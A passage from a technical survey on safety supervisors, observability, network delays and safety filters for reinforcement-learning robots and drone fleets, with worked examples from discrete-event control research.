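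Wete and colleagues found no violation of the safety rules, which they wrote by hand as conditions in PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models. They did not synthesise a supervisor because that required too much computation for a model of this size. They then used statistical model checking, which tests a property on randomly sampled runs. For the welding cell, 113 runs were enough to accept that a cycle finishes with a probability of at least 98%, and the check took about four seconds. The same method worked for up to ten robots and forty tasks.

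A sample of 113 runs provides much weaker evidence than a proof. Even if all the runs finished, a failure rate of 2.6% would still produce that result one time in twenty. The study uses a learned policy and several robots, but it lacks the controllability guarantee and maximal permissiveness that synthesis would provide.

### What the supervisor costs in reward

A supervisor can never increase the highest reward a policy could earn, because it only removes policies. At the junction, it adds two steps, which reduces the best achievable value from 5.31 to 4.30, a loss of 19%. The loss depends on the discount factor, and with γ at 0.99 it would be only 2%.

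A maximally permissive supervisor keeps this loss as small as possible. Any policy that works under a stricter supervisor is still available under the more permissive one, so the best achievable reward cannot be lower. But this guarantee covers only the best policy, which training may not find in a limited time. Neto's robot did much better under his strict interaction supervisor because it had fewer bad options to explore.

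For a small model, an engineer can calculate the best achievable reward with and without the supervisor and compare both with the trained policy's reward. Suppose the trained policy at the junction earns 3.50. The safety rule then accounts for 1.01 of the missing reward (5.31 − 4.30), and imperfect training accounts for the other 0.80 (4.30 − 3.50). More training could recover only the 0.80. To recover the rest, the engineer would have to change the robots or the rule.

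### When the original optimum can still be learned

In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023), Peter Chen asks whether a supervised robot can still learn the values it would have learned without a supervisor. Q-learning can find those values only if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. A rule that always disables a certain action in a certain state prevents this, but a rule that depends on how the robot reached the state may still leave every action available on some visits.

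Chen proves that, in a known, deterministic environment, a supervisor enforcing exactly the set 𝓛 of allowed action sequences preserves optimality if and only if 𝓛 covers the environment. 𝓛 covers the environment if, for every non-goal state s and every action a, some sequence l in 𝓛 leads to s and la (l followed by a) is also in 𝓛.

He illustrates this with a four-by-four grid in which the robot has to get from the top left to the bottom right. If the robot must not move right twice in a row, the specification covers the grid. A robot that has just moved right into a square may not move right again, but it can return to the same square from below and then move right. If the robot may move right only immediately after moving down, the specification does not cover the grid, because no downward move ends in the top row and the robot can therefore never move right there.

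A program can check the condition before training. It forms the product of the specification and the environment, in which each square may have several copies with different histories. For each square, the program collects the actions enabled in any copy. If every action appears for every square except the goal, the specification covers the grid.

The term "optimality-preserving" refers to what the robot can learn under the supervisor, not how much reward it can get. The rule that allows right moves only after down moves fails the condition, but the robot can still reach the goal in six steps by alternating down and right, which is as short as any route without the rule. If the goal is instead at the top right and the robot must not move right twice in a row, the condition holds, but the shortest route grows from three steps to five, and the discounted value of a reward of 10 falls from 7.29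 to 5.90.

Chen's condition is therefore useful when the restriction applies only during training. One of his examples is a robot whose faulty motor is more likely to fail after consecutive right turns. After a repair, the robot can use the unrestricted values it has learned. If the supervisor stays on, these values are wrong, and a robot that relies on them can get stuck like the one at the junction. Supervised Q-learning avoids this because it learns the values of acting under the supervisor. Chen's theorem also does not cover faults or other uncontrollable events.

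### Penalties without a supervisor

In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems*, Dony uses penalties instead of a synthesised supervisor. The model has three ordinary states and one state to avoid. In state 2, an uncontrollable event b leads to state 3, while a controllable event a leads to the state to avoid. The learning program chooses whether to enable a as well as b, and receives a 1,000-point penalty if the system enters the state to avoid.

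When all other rewards were zero, the program learned a value of −628.33 for enabling both events and 0 for enabling only b. It then selected the safe option, but only after trying the unsafe one. Standard synthesis would disable a in state 2 by checking the transitions once, without training.

The results became less clear when Dony added positive rewards for the other transitions. In one version, the safe choice had a value of 68.45 and the unsafe one 18.54. In another, with uncertain transitions, the values were 68.45 and 59.21. The policy still selects the safe choice in both versions, but in the second a fairly small estimation error could lead it to select the unsafe one.

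The value of 59.21 also does not fit the probabilities Dony gives. Enabling both events has a 0.2 probability of leading to the state to avoid, so the penalty alone should contribute −200. Given the learned values of the states they lead to, the other outcomes can add at most about 59, so the correct value should be about −141 or lower. The learned table has a large error where accuracy matters most, and no other component would stop the robot from acting on it.

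Dony's last algorithm also learns prohibitions. After a violation, it searches the history for the latest controllable event it could observe and removes that event from the list of possible events in the state where it happened. This resembles the backward steps of synthesis, except that a violation has to occur before the program can prevent the next one. The program learns no prohibition for a rare fault that never occurs in training. The results show that the program can learn to prefer the safe choice in a four-state example, but not that it will avoid violations in general.

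### Learning how supervisors should cooperate

Learning can also replace just the most computationally demanding part of synthesis. Engineers often compute a separate small supervisor for each requirement because the combined model would be too large. Together, these supervisors can block the system, for example when one waits for an event that another has disabled. An additional supervisor, called a coordinator, can resolve these conflicts, but computing it can be as hard as the original problem.

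In *Nonblocking Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a team from Lanzhou Jiaotong University and KTH synthesised the small supervisors in the usual way, then trained a coordinator with Q-learning. The training estimated the value of each controllable event in each state, using positive rewards for completing tasks and negative rewards for deadlocks.

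A normal learned policy picks one event at a time, so it visits only a small part of the safe states. To make the coordinator more permissive, the team used K-means clustering to split the events in each state into a high-value group and a low-value group. The coordinator enables every event in the high-value group. This increased the number of reachable nonblocking states from 56 to 72 in a model of a factory transfer line, and from 481 to 3,558 in a model with automated guided vehicles.

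The synthesised supervisors still enforce the individual requirements here, because the coordinator can only disable further events. Nonblocking, however, depends on the learned values. The team's working hypothesis, which is not a theorem, is that the events with high values are the ones a maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor would enable. Simply dividing events into two groups can also disable harmless ones, since some go in the lower group even if all are good. With 3,558 states, a program can check every state for blocking after training, but this becomes impractical for the very large systems that made learning attractive.

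### Replacing the table with a neural network

Raman and colleagues, Neto, Zielinski, and Wete and colleagues store their values in tables, which soon become too large when there are many robots. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. *Nonblocking Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems via Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work by Konishi and colleagues in which deep learning quickly finds a sub-optimal solution and supervisory control restricts it to safe behaviour.

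The mask works the same way with a network, but including disabled actions in the learning rule's maximum can do more damage than it does with a table. A table leaves the value of an untried action at its starting point, while a network estimates it from what it has learned about other actions, and the estimate can be far too high. These errors then spread to the values of enabled actions, and they go uncorrected because the robot never takes the disabled actions.

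Programs that train networks to estimate action values often store past steps and reuse them. Each stored step must include the supervisor's state or the mask for the next decision, so that the program takes the maximum value only over the actions the supervisor allows next. Other methods adjust action probabilities directly instead of learning action values. They must use the probabilities after masking, because the robot's actions came from those, not from the network's original output.

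## Matching the automaton to physical robots

The proofs so far are about strings of events. A physical robot produces voltages, radio messages and continuous movement, which a program has to turn into events such as "leave₁". A proof about the automaton applies to the robots only if every physical change that matters appears as an event, in the right order, before the supervisor has to act on it.

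The program that generates the events belongs to the plant, even if it runs on the same chip as the supervisor. Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, point out that on a microcontroller the designer writes both this program and the supervisor. They therefore split the software into a plant part, which carries out the robot's behaviour in its current state or cell, and a supervisor part, which determines when the robot may move to another. A bug in the plant part, like a slipping brake, means the automaton no longer matches the robot.

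### When the supervisor misses events

An event is observable if the supervisor receives a report of it and unobservable otherwise. Some events can go unobserved without harm. At the crossing with the two fast robots, the supervisor disables "start" for one robot whenever the other is not Away. This rule depends on "start" and "leave" but not on "enter", so the engineer can leave out the sensor at the entrance.

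Missing "leave₁" is more serious. After "start₁", the supervisor cannot determine whether robot 1 is Approaching, Crossing or Away again. Starting robot 2 is safe only if robot 1 is Away, so the supervisor has to keep "start₂" disabled. It can still enable "start₁", because that event can happen only when robot 1 is back in Away. Robot 1 may therefore keep repeating its cycle while robot 2 never starts.

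The formal condition is observability, which Lin and Wonham introduced in *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1988). Let P(s) be the string that remains after erasing the unobservable events from s. A specification K is observable if, for any two strings s and s′ in K̄ with P(s) = P(s′) and any controllable event σ,

sσ ∈ K̄ and s′σ ∈ L together imply s′σ ∈ K̄.

In words, if two histories look the same to the supervisor, no event may be allowed after one and forbidden after the other. At the crossing without reports of "leave₁", the histories s = "start₁, enter₁, leave₁" and s′ = "start₁" both look like "start₁", but "start₂" is allowed only after s, so the condition fails. For a specification that concerns safety alone, a supervisor that produces exactly K̄ exists if and only if K is controllable and observable.

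A supervisor that misses events can still work with a state estimate, the set of all states the plant might be in:

1. Begin with the initial state and every state the plant can reach from it through unobservable events.
2. When a report of an event arrives, discard the states in which that event is impossible and move the others to their next states.
3. Add every state the plant can now reach through unobservable events that the supervisor has not disabled.
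4. Enable a controllable event only if, in every state of the estimate, it is either impossible or leads to a state that survived synthesis.

The last step has to cover every state in the estimate because the real plant could be in any of them, and the guarantee applies to every run. If an event is safe in only 99 of 100 possible states, there is a run in which the plant is in the unsafe state.

A plant with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty estimates, which is 511 for the nine-state crossing and 65,535 for the sixteen-state version. A program can avoid storing them all by updating the current estimate as reports arrive. The learned policy's mask depends on this estimate, so the same physical situation can have different masks, and the policy should train with the estimate as part of its input.

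### A lost drone with several possible positions

Burns and colleagues apply state estimates to a group of ten simulated drones. The drones patrol the middle cell of a five-by-five grid, where they have reliable GPS. In the other 24 cells, a drone can detect that it has changed cells but cannot determine which cell it is in. The area outside the grid is a no-fly zone. In cells 10 and 16, interference can push a drone into the no-fly zone without the drone detecting it. The model represents this as an uncontrollable and unobservable event.

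In each trial, a fault moves one drone to an outer cell. A recovery supervisor has to bring it back, starting from an estimate, which is the set of cells where the drone might be. The algorithm treats this as a game in which the supervisor chooses which events to enable and the plant responds with any observable event that is then possible. Each response updates the estimate. Suppose the drone may be in cell 1 or 2, both in the top row. It searches north, finds the border of its cell and can then either cross it or turn back. Crossing would lead to the no-fly zone, so the algorithm removes that option and the drone turns back to search in another direction.

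Burns and colleagues tested four initial estimates and measured the time until the drone was back in the middle cell:

| Possible cells | Actual starting cell and recovery time |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1: 38.1 s; 2: 32.5 s |
| 1, 6, 11 | 1: 110.3 s; 6: 129.0 s; 11: 16.4 s |
| 1, 2, 6, 7 | 1: 65.9 s; 2: 262.5 s; 6: 27.5 s; 7: 122.9 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | no safe supervisor |

A drone in cell 1 flies east twice and south twice if the estimate contains only cells 1 and 2. If the estimate also contains cells 6 and 7, the drone goes south, back north and south again on the way. A drone from cell 6 would have been home after the first move south. The algorithm accepts the detour because it takes any winning option it finds rather than looking for the fastest. Burns and colleagues say the times are not meant to show that any route is the best.

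The fourth estimate has no solution because, as the map shows, no direction is safe from all five cells in the top row. Flying north leaves the grid from any of them, flying west leaves it from cell 1, and flying east leaves it from cell 5. Flying south is safe from the first four cells but takes a drone in cell 5 into cell 10. The supervisor therefore permits no movement and the drone stalls, which keeps it out of the no-fly zone for as long as its battery lasts. A sensor that could rule out cell 5 would make south a safe first move.

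The study uses a synthesised supervisor with several robots but no learned policy. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion and carries out only the beginning of the plan, flies the drones between cells. Burns and colleagues mention that the algorithm could keep the maximally permissive decisions instead of picking one. A learned policy could then choose among them, but it might fly the drones in circles, so the recovery would need another rule to guarantee progress.

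All the results come from simulations in which one drone is lost at a time. The computation grows exponentially with the number of plant states and events, and running it on a drone's own hardware remains future work.

### Late and lost messages

A supervisor that receives every event can still act on old information. According to *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), standard supervisory control assumes that events happen instantly and messages arrive in the order they were sent. Research on networked supervisory control drops these assumptions for the channel that carries reports to the supervisor, the channel that carries its decisions to the robots, or both. It usually assumes a known upper limit on the delay, measured in seconds or number of events. A message delayed beyond the limit counts as lost.

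State estimates can account for late reports. If reports of up to N events may still be in transit, the estimate must include every state that the plant could have reached through up to N further events. A late "leave₁" then only makes robot 2 wait longer.

Late decisions are harder to handle. Suppose the supervisor sends each robot a list of permitted events, and the robots keep using the last list they received. When both robots are Away, both lists permit "start". Robot 1 starts, but the new list for robot 2 is delayed, so robot 2 starts as well.

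Zhu and colleagues give the condition that rules this out, called network controllability. Let K contain all prefixes of its strings, and let s₋ᵢ be the string s without its last i events. K is network controllable for a delay of up to M events if the following holds for every string s in K and every event σ that the plant can produce after s: if σ is uncontrollable, or K allowed it after any of s₋₁, …, s₋M, then sσ is also in K. The crossing fails this test even with M = 1, because K allows "start₂" before robot 1 starts but forbids it afterwards. A specification can fail even when every event is controllable, so better brakes would not help.

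One remedy is to make the robots take turns. After "start₁, enter₁, leave₁", it is robot 2's turn. A list that is one or two events old is harmless, because the events it permits are impossible while robot 1 is Away. A list that is three events old still permits "start₁", so robot 1 could go out of turn. Alternation therefore tolerates delays of up to two events at the crossing. However, a robot with a parcel may have to wait for one that has nothing to deliver.

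When both channels have delays and losses within known limits, a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is network controllable and meets a matching condition for delayed observations. This theorem tests a given specification but does not compute a smaller one when the test fails. Zhu and colleagues also review a method that synthesises a supervisor. Because random delays can lead to different decisions after the same string, the method uses two languages for the closed loop, one containing the strings that occur under all delays and the other containing those that occur under at least some. The safety requirement must hold for the second, larger language.

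Testing for delays can take a long time. For one of the conditions in the survey, the time grows with the number of uncontrollable events raised to the power of the delay limit. Ten robots with two uncontrollable events each have 20 in total, so a limit of five events gives a factor of 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

Sending single commands instead of lists avoids the double start, because the runtime loop counts "start₁" as soon as it sends the command. But the network can delay a command. If the program assumes the command to robot 1 was lost and starts robot 2, the old command may still arrive and set robot 1 moving. Each command therefore needs an expiry time, as a robot's permission to choose an action does, and the program must not treat the command as lost before that time.

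*Modeling and Analysis of Networked Discrete Event Systems with Multiple Control Channels* (2020) considers decisions that travel to different actuators over separate channels, each with its own delays and losses. Handing the turn from robot 1 to robot 2 is then risky, because robot 2 may receive its permission before robot 1 receives the withdrawal. The program should withdraw robot 1's permission and wait for an acknowledgement before giving permission to robot 2.

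Reports can also arrive out of order. Sequence numbers restore the order of reports from one robot, but ordering reports from different robots requires their clocks to agree. When the order is unknown, the state estimate has to include the states that result from every possible order.

### Faults in the controller program

Many industrial controllers read all their inputs at fixed intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds. Two events that happen between consecutive readings reach the program together, but the automaton can only represent one event at a time. The program can process them in either order if both orders lead to the same state. Otherwise it has to keep track of both possible states, as it does when reports arrive out of order.

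A program can miss a signal that starts and ends between two sensor readings. For example, a part 10 centimetres long that passes a light sensor at 2 metres per second blocks the light for 50 milliseconds. If the program reads the sensor at slightly longer intervals than that, it may never detect the part. The interval must be shorter than the shortest signal, or the hardware must store the signal until the program has read it.

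The opposite fault is to count one event several times. For example, a rule may allow robot 1 to start at most three times in a row while robot 2 has a parcel. A programmer might write one statement per transition: if the count is 0 and "start₁" has occurred, set it to 1; if the count is 1 and "start₁" has occurred, set it to 2; and so on. When the program runs these statements in order, a single start takes the count from 0 to 3. Here the supervisor only becomes too strict, but the same mistake in another automaton could make the program skip a state in which an event should be disabled. The program must let each event trigger at most one transition in each automaton.

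### A decision that comes after the action has begun

The delay τ in the braking formula is the sum of all delays between a physical change and the robot's reaction. Suppose a report can wait 0.05 seconds for the next reading, the radio takes up to 0.2 seconds, the computation 0.05 and the brakes 0.1. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 0.8 metres before it begins to brake and another 2 metres while braking. If someone later installs a slower neural network, the engineer must recheck which events are controllable.

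Some safety layers detect a bad action only after the robot has carried it out. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) studies one for a 6,000-kilogram mobile robot. It follows the Simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller, here the learned one, with a trusted backup. A monitor checks the result of each learned action every 50 milliseconds and switches to the backup if the result is unacceptable. A faster loop controls the actuators 1,000 times per second.

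A rejected action may already have undone some progress. Shahna and colleagues measure the remaining work with a number V, which is zero at the goal. If a rejected action can raise V by at most Δ, the backup controller must lower it by at least δ, with δ greater than Δ, before the learned policy may continue. Each full cycle of rejection and recovery then lowers V by at least δ − Δ. If V is at most 10, Δ is 0.5 and δ is 1, there can be at most 21 recoveries before the robot reaches its goal.

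In 20 simulated runs, the robot reached the goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it. The learned policy also reached the goal in all 20 runs without supervision, so these runs do not show that the robot needed a supervisor. On the real robot, the backup controller took over eight times in 24 trials and returned control to the policy each time. Shahna and colleagues did not verify the conditions of their proof for this robot.

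Their proof concerns reaching the goal, and they check the state at the end of a learned action but not the movement leading to it. A monitor of this kind cannot prevent a collision caused by a single action. If the supervisor's decision always comes one action late, the engineer has to model that delay so that synthesis also deletes states in which one more unsuitable action would be fatal.

### Covering continuous motion with cells

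A robot moves continuously, and the same command can take it to different cells depending on where in the first cell it started. The automaton therefore needs a transition to every cell that command could take the robot to.

Suppose a corridor consists of cells 1 metre long, and a command moves a robot forward 1 metre, with an error of up to 10 centimetres. If the robot starts in the first cell, between 0 and 1 metre, it will stop between 0.9 and 2.1 metres, which could be in the first, second or third cell. If another robot is in the third cell, the supervisor must disable the command, even though nearly every attempt would end safely in the second. The command is controllable, but the supervisor cannot choose where the robot stops, so each possible arrival is an uncontrollable event.

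The automaton over-approximates the robot's motion, because it contains all the real movements and usually some impossible ones. A supervisor that keeps every run of the automaton safe also keeps the real robot safe, but it may disable harmless commands. Smaller cells make the approximation more accurate. With cells 10 centimetres long, the same command still has three possible results, but together they cover only 30 centimetres. But smaller cells also make the automaton larger. For a state with two position and two velocity coordinates, dividing each coordinate into ten times as many parts multiplies the number of cells by 10,000.

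Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, use this method for a robot arm that learns movements from human demonstrations. The learned part is a function that gives a desired velocity for each position, and an ordinary controller turns this into accelerations. If Q(ξ) is the cell that contains the physical state ξ, and F(ξ, u) is the set of states that the arm may reach from ξ with input u, the abstract transitions F_abs must satisfy

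Q(F(ξ, u)) ⊆ F_abs(Q(ξ), u).

The set F(ξ, u) accounts for bounded disturbances. An algorithm uses the abstract transitions to compute the winning set, the cells from which the arm can be guaranteed to reach its goal without a collision. It also stores the inputs that keep the arm within this set.

At each decision, the program predicts every cell the arm might reach under the ordinary controller's command. If all of those cells are in the winning set, the arm carries out the command. Otherwise, the program picks a stored input that stays close to the learned path. Kumar and colleagues call this component a supervisor, but it works more like a shield because it replaces commands.

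Kumar and colleagues' guarantee depends on five conditions. The transitions must cover every possible movement, and the abstract safe and goal sets must be sound. The difference between the intended and actual acceleration must stay within the disturbance bound. The obstacles in the model must match the real ones, and the safety margin must be large enough for the gripper and tool, because the model tracks only one point on the arm. The abstract safe set should be an under-approximation, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as an over-approximation. A cell that is partly inside an obstacle must count as unsafe, or the arm could hit the obstacle without leaving the set.

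When obstacles move, a server recomputes the winning set while the arm is working. The obstacles must not change faster than the server can respond. If the server finds no winning set, the program may carry out the unchecked command, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Filters that correct a continuous command

A safety filter can also work without cells. It takes the acceleration or velocity that the policy commands and makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe.

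One kind uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is at least zero wherever the robot is safe. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. For a robot approaching a stop line, h can be the distance to the line. Its rate of change is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 1 per second, a robot half a metre from the line may drive at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy asks for 1.5, the filter reduces the command to 0.5.

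The robot must also be able to follow the reduced command. Keeping to this limit from 2 metres per second requires a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes in the earlier example can deliver. A better choice for h is the distance left after braking, d − v²/(2a). The filter then accounts for states from which it is already too late to avoid a violation, as the backward steps of synthesis do for an automaton.

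A predictive filter instead checks a planned movement over a short period. Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to fly a single drone to its target and then used it for six. The policy has no information about the other drones, so a central filter has to keep them apart. Ten times per second, the filter looks for accelerations that minimise

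Σ λᵢ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ*‖²,

where uᵢ* is the acceleration the policy wants for drone i, uᵢ is the corrected one and λᵢ is a weight. If the drones kept these accelerations for the next 2 seconds, they would have to avoid each other, the obstacles and the walls. "Avoid each other" is a difficult condition to optimise, because a drone can pass another on either side. The filter replaces it with a straight dividing line for each pair, which rules out some safe movements but makes the problem quick to solve.

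In simulations from 500 random starting arrangements, the drones never violated the safety conditions. They completed the task in 80.6% of cases and got stuck in the rest. In a flight with six real drones, the learned policy needed 27.1 seconds, while a simple controller that heads straight for the target needed 60 seconds with the same filter. The proof assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution at every step. This was true in all these tests, but Vinod and colleagues did not prove that it always is.

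The later version, *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024), also accounts for uncertainty about the drones' positions and movements. It requires each plan to end outside the avoid set, which contains the states from which a drone cannot avoid a collision. The avoid set is the continuous counterpart of the states that synthesis deletes. For speed, the filter uses an approximation that ignores random disturbances after the end of the plan.

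In 100 simulations, the drones completed the task 99 times with this extra condition and 92 times without it. The failures included collisions and numerical problems in the solver. The condition also reduced the median time from 325 steps to 236. On six real drones, the filter took less than 0.06 seconds per step, within the 0.1 seconds available.

The new guarantee limits the probability of a collision. Safaoui and colleagues allowed each pair of drones a collision risk of 1% over a plan of ten steps, or 0.1% per step. Six drones form 15 pairs, so the limits total 1.5% per step. After 67 steps, which take less than 7 seconds, the sum exceeds 100% and no longer provides a useful limit on the risk for the whole flight. The actual risk is probably far lower, since most pairs are far apart most of the time, but the stated limits do not prove this.

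Kumar and colleagues later compared their cell-based method with a barrier filter in 300 simulated arm movements. The filter also used a control Lyapunov function, which pulls the arm towards its goal much as a barrier function keeps it away from obstacles.

| Result | Cell-based method | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.67% | 65.67% |
| Collision | 0% | 18% |
| Acceleration limit violated | 0% | 43.33% |
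| Returned to the learned path | 93.33% | 53.33% |
| Average variation in acceleration | 0.249 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² |

The cell-based method was safer but moved the arm less smoothly, probably because it can choose only from a limited list of accelerations. The barrier filter in this comparison could relax its safety condition when the optimisation problem had no solution, and Kumar and colleagues used the settings from an earlier paper, so the result does not show that barrier filters in general cause collisions. The obstacles in these trials did not move.

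Even the cell-based method failed in 13 of the 300 trials, mainly because the arm ran out of time or exceeded its joint limits. The automaton describes the position and velocity of the end of the arm but not the joint angles, so it could not rule out violations of the joint limits. Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on one real arm, but they did not test a team of robots. The real arm reached its goal while people pushed it and a virtual obstacle moved in its way.

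### A supervisor above and a filter below

Cells and filters have complementary weaknesses. An automaton with cells small enough for precise steering would be far too large if there were many robots. A filter steers precisely but accounts for only the next few seconds, and Vinod and colleagues' drones got stuck in almost a fifth of their simulated tasks.

An engineer can therefore give the supervisor large cells and leave the movement inside them to a filter. The supervisor decides which cells each robot may enter, and a learned policy chooses among the permitted moves. A second learned policy can steer the robot, with the filter correcting its accelerations. For the proof about the automaton to hold, the filter and the robot must together ensure that:

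- the robot's whole body stays inside the cells it has permission to use;
- the robot reports leaving a cell only when no part of it remains there;
- the robot can always stop within its permitted cells if it receives no further permission.

In return, the supervisor must not withdraw a cell while the robot is still in it. If the supervisor never assigns the same cell to two robots at once, they cannot collide. Each robot's filter then only has to keep it within its own cells and away from fixed obstacles, so six drones no longer need the 15 pairwise conditions. This wastes space, because a robot reserves a whole cell even when it occupies only one corner.

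A filter can also make the supervisor more permissive by limiting the fast robots' speed early enough for them to stop at the line. This makes "enter" controllable, so synthesis keeps the same three extra states as it would with better brakes.

However, the filter may fail to find a solution, for instance after a gust of wind. The model should include this failure as an uncontrollable event that can move the robot into a neighbouring cell, so that the supervisor keeps enough room free beforehand. If the filter guarantees its conditions only with a certain probability, the guarantee proved for the automaton is also only probabilistic. A risk of one in a million per move adds up to as much as 1% over 10,000 moves.

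Burns and colleagues control their drones with a supervisor above a continuous controller, though that controller is not learned. They see an advantage in being able to replace either layer with few changes to the other. An engineer could replace their controller with a learned one without synthesizing a new supervisor, but only if a filter keeps the drones within the permitted cells and makes them stop in time.

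## Supervising many robots

A supervisor that assigns crossings and cells has to account for every robot that might use them. A single supervisor is easy to compute for two robots, but with ten or a hundred, the model can become too large, or the robots may have no reliable link to a central computer. Engineers then divide the supervisor into parts. This saves computation or communication, but the parts together may not guarantee everything a single supervisor would.

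### How the model grows

Suppose n of the fast robots share one crossing. Each is Away, Approaching or Crossing, so the product has 3ⁿ states. An approaching robot cannot brake, so the supervisor may let only one robot out at a time. This leaves 1 + 2n safe states, one in which all robots are Away and two for each robot, in which it is Approaching or Crossing while the others are Away. If the robots could stop at the line, any number could wait there while one crossed, which gives 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹ safe states.

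| Robots | States in the product | Safe states, robots cannot brake | Safe states, robots can brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 243 | 11 | 112 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 21 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 41 | 11,534,336 |

For robots that cannot brake, the supervisor needs only two states, "all Away" and "one robot out", however many robots there are.

A small answer can still take a long time to compute. For ten robots, the standard algorithm builds all 59,049 states and then deletes all but the 21 safe ones. A program that searches forward from the initial state would have to look at no more than 201 states, which are those 21 and the 180 in which exactly two robots are out. A collision is at most two "enter" events away from any of those 180, so the program doesn't need to search past them.

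This shortcut works because the collision is close. In another plant, the uncontrollable path to a forbidden state might run through thousands of states and involve many robots. The program must follow all such paths before it can classify a state as safe, and it must also find a path to a completed task. The crossing was easy to solve by hand because the robots are identical and share no events. Ramadge and Wonham found a polynomial-time method for this case.

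### One supervisor for each requirement

*Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1988) proposed computing a separate supervisor for each requirement and running all the supervisors together. A controllable event is enabled only if every supervisor whose model includes it enables it. Each safety requirement still holds, because the other supervisors can only disable more events. The engineer can add a requirement later without changing the existing supervisors.

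Each of these supervisors still uses a model of the whole plant. Queiroz and Cury's local modular method, from 2000, builds each supervisor from only the parts of the plant that share an event with its requirement. Suppose ten robots use five crossings, with two robots at each. The full product has 59,049 states, while the five local plants have nine states each, or 45 in total. The five supervisors cannot interfere with one another because they have no events in common.

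Lopes and colleagues compared the methods on the four tasks in their swarm study. The plant here is a single robot, made up of its motors, sensors and radio. The table gives the total number of states and transitions in the supervisors:

| Task | Single supervisor | Modular | Local modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation | 128 states, 696 transitions | 256, 1,720 | 32, 103 |
| Aggregation | 7, 18 | 8, 28 | 8, 20 |
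| Object clustering | 13, 48 | 12, 66 | 12, 48 |
| Group formation | 130, 531 | 488, 5,768 | 79, 452 |

The modular supervisors needed the most memory in every task, since each is built from the whole plant. The local supervisors needed the least in three of the four tasks. The storage format uses one byte per state and three per transition, so the segregation task takes 341 bytes with local supervisors and 2,216 with a single supervisor. This matters on very small robots, where the supervisor shares memory with the other software.

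### When separate supervisors block each other

Two supervisors that each let the robots finish when used alone can prevent them from finishing when used together. For the two robots that must pass through cells A and B in opposite directions without reversing, one supervisor allows at most one robot in A, and another allows at most one in B. If robot 1 enters A and robot 2 enters B, neither can move on, because each needs the cell the other occupies.

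The A supervisor has no rule against two robots in B, so on its own it would let robot 1 move on to B, which frees A for robot 2. The B supervisor alone would likewise let robot 2 move on to A. But when both run, the A supervisor disables robot 2's move and the B supervisor disables robot 1's, so neither robot can ever leave.

Wonham and Ramadge give the condition that rules this out. Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of completed tasks that the two supervisors allow, and write pre(K) for the prefix closure of K. The supervisors are nonconflicting if

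pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

Two supervisors are nonconflicting if, whenever both allow a string, some continuation completes the task under both. The string "robot 1 enters A, robot 2 enters B" breaks this condition, because each supervisor allows a different continuation. If two maximally permissive nonblocking supervisors are nonconflicting, their combination is nonblocking and as permissive as a single supervisor for both requirements. The condition always holds when every state is marked, so an engineer who cares only about safety can skip the check.

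In this kind of conflict, two healthy robots stand still and report no faults. Each supervisor is correct according to its own model, but the resulting mask allows the learned policy only to wait. In a large fleet the other robots keep moving, so operators may not notice until a queue forms. A conflict can also leave robots repeating a cycle of enabled events with no way to finish, which is even harder to spot. Logging which supervisor disabled each event helps. For cells A and B, the log would show each supervisor blocking the robot that the other one needs to move.

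Training can hide a conflict too. A simulator usually ends an episode after a time limit, so a deadlock appears only as a low-reward episode. The policy may learn to avoid sending both robots in at once, but nothing guarantees it will do so in situations that were rare in training.

To find conflicts, Lopes and colleagues combine all the modular supervisors and compare the result with the single supervisor for all requirements. If the two differ, they merge the conflicting requirements into one supervisor. For cells A and B, merging gives back the single supervisor that lets one robot through at a time. This check requires the large computation that modular synthesis was meant to avoid, so modular synthesis saves memory on the robot but doesn't reduce the work at the design stage.

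### When each robot receives only some events

The supervisors for cells A and B receive every event in their models. A fleet without a central computer may instead use decentralised supervision, in which each robot has its own supervisor that receives only that robot's events and can disable only that robot's commands.

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, use a condition called co-observability to determine when such a team is good enough. An event happens only if every supervisor that can disable it leaves it enabled, so one correct objection is sufficient. Let Pᵢ(s) be the part of the string s that supervisor i observes. A specification K is co-observable if, for every string s in K̄ and every controllable event σ that the plant can produce after s but K̄ forbids, there is a supervisor i that can disable σ and for which

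no string s′ in K̄ has both Pᵢ(s′) = Pᵢ(s) and s′σ ∈ K̄.

Co-observability requires that, whenever an event must be disabled, at least one supervisor that controls it can rule out every history after which the event would be allowed. With one supervisor, this is ordinary observability. Decentralised supervisors that produce exactly K exist if and only if K is controllable and co-observable. If the closed loop must be nonblocking, K must also satisfy the usual condition on marking.

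The crossing fails this test. After "start₂", a supervisor must disable "start₁". Robot 1's supervisor could do so, but it has observed nothing, so it can't distinguish this situation from the one where both robots are Away and "start₁" is allowed. Robot 2's supervisor has observed "start₂" but can't control robot 1.

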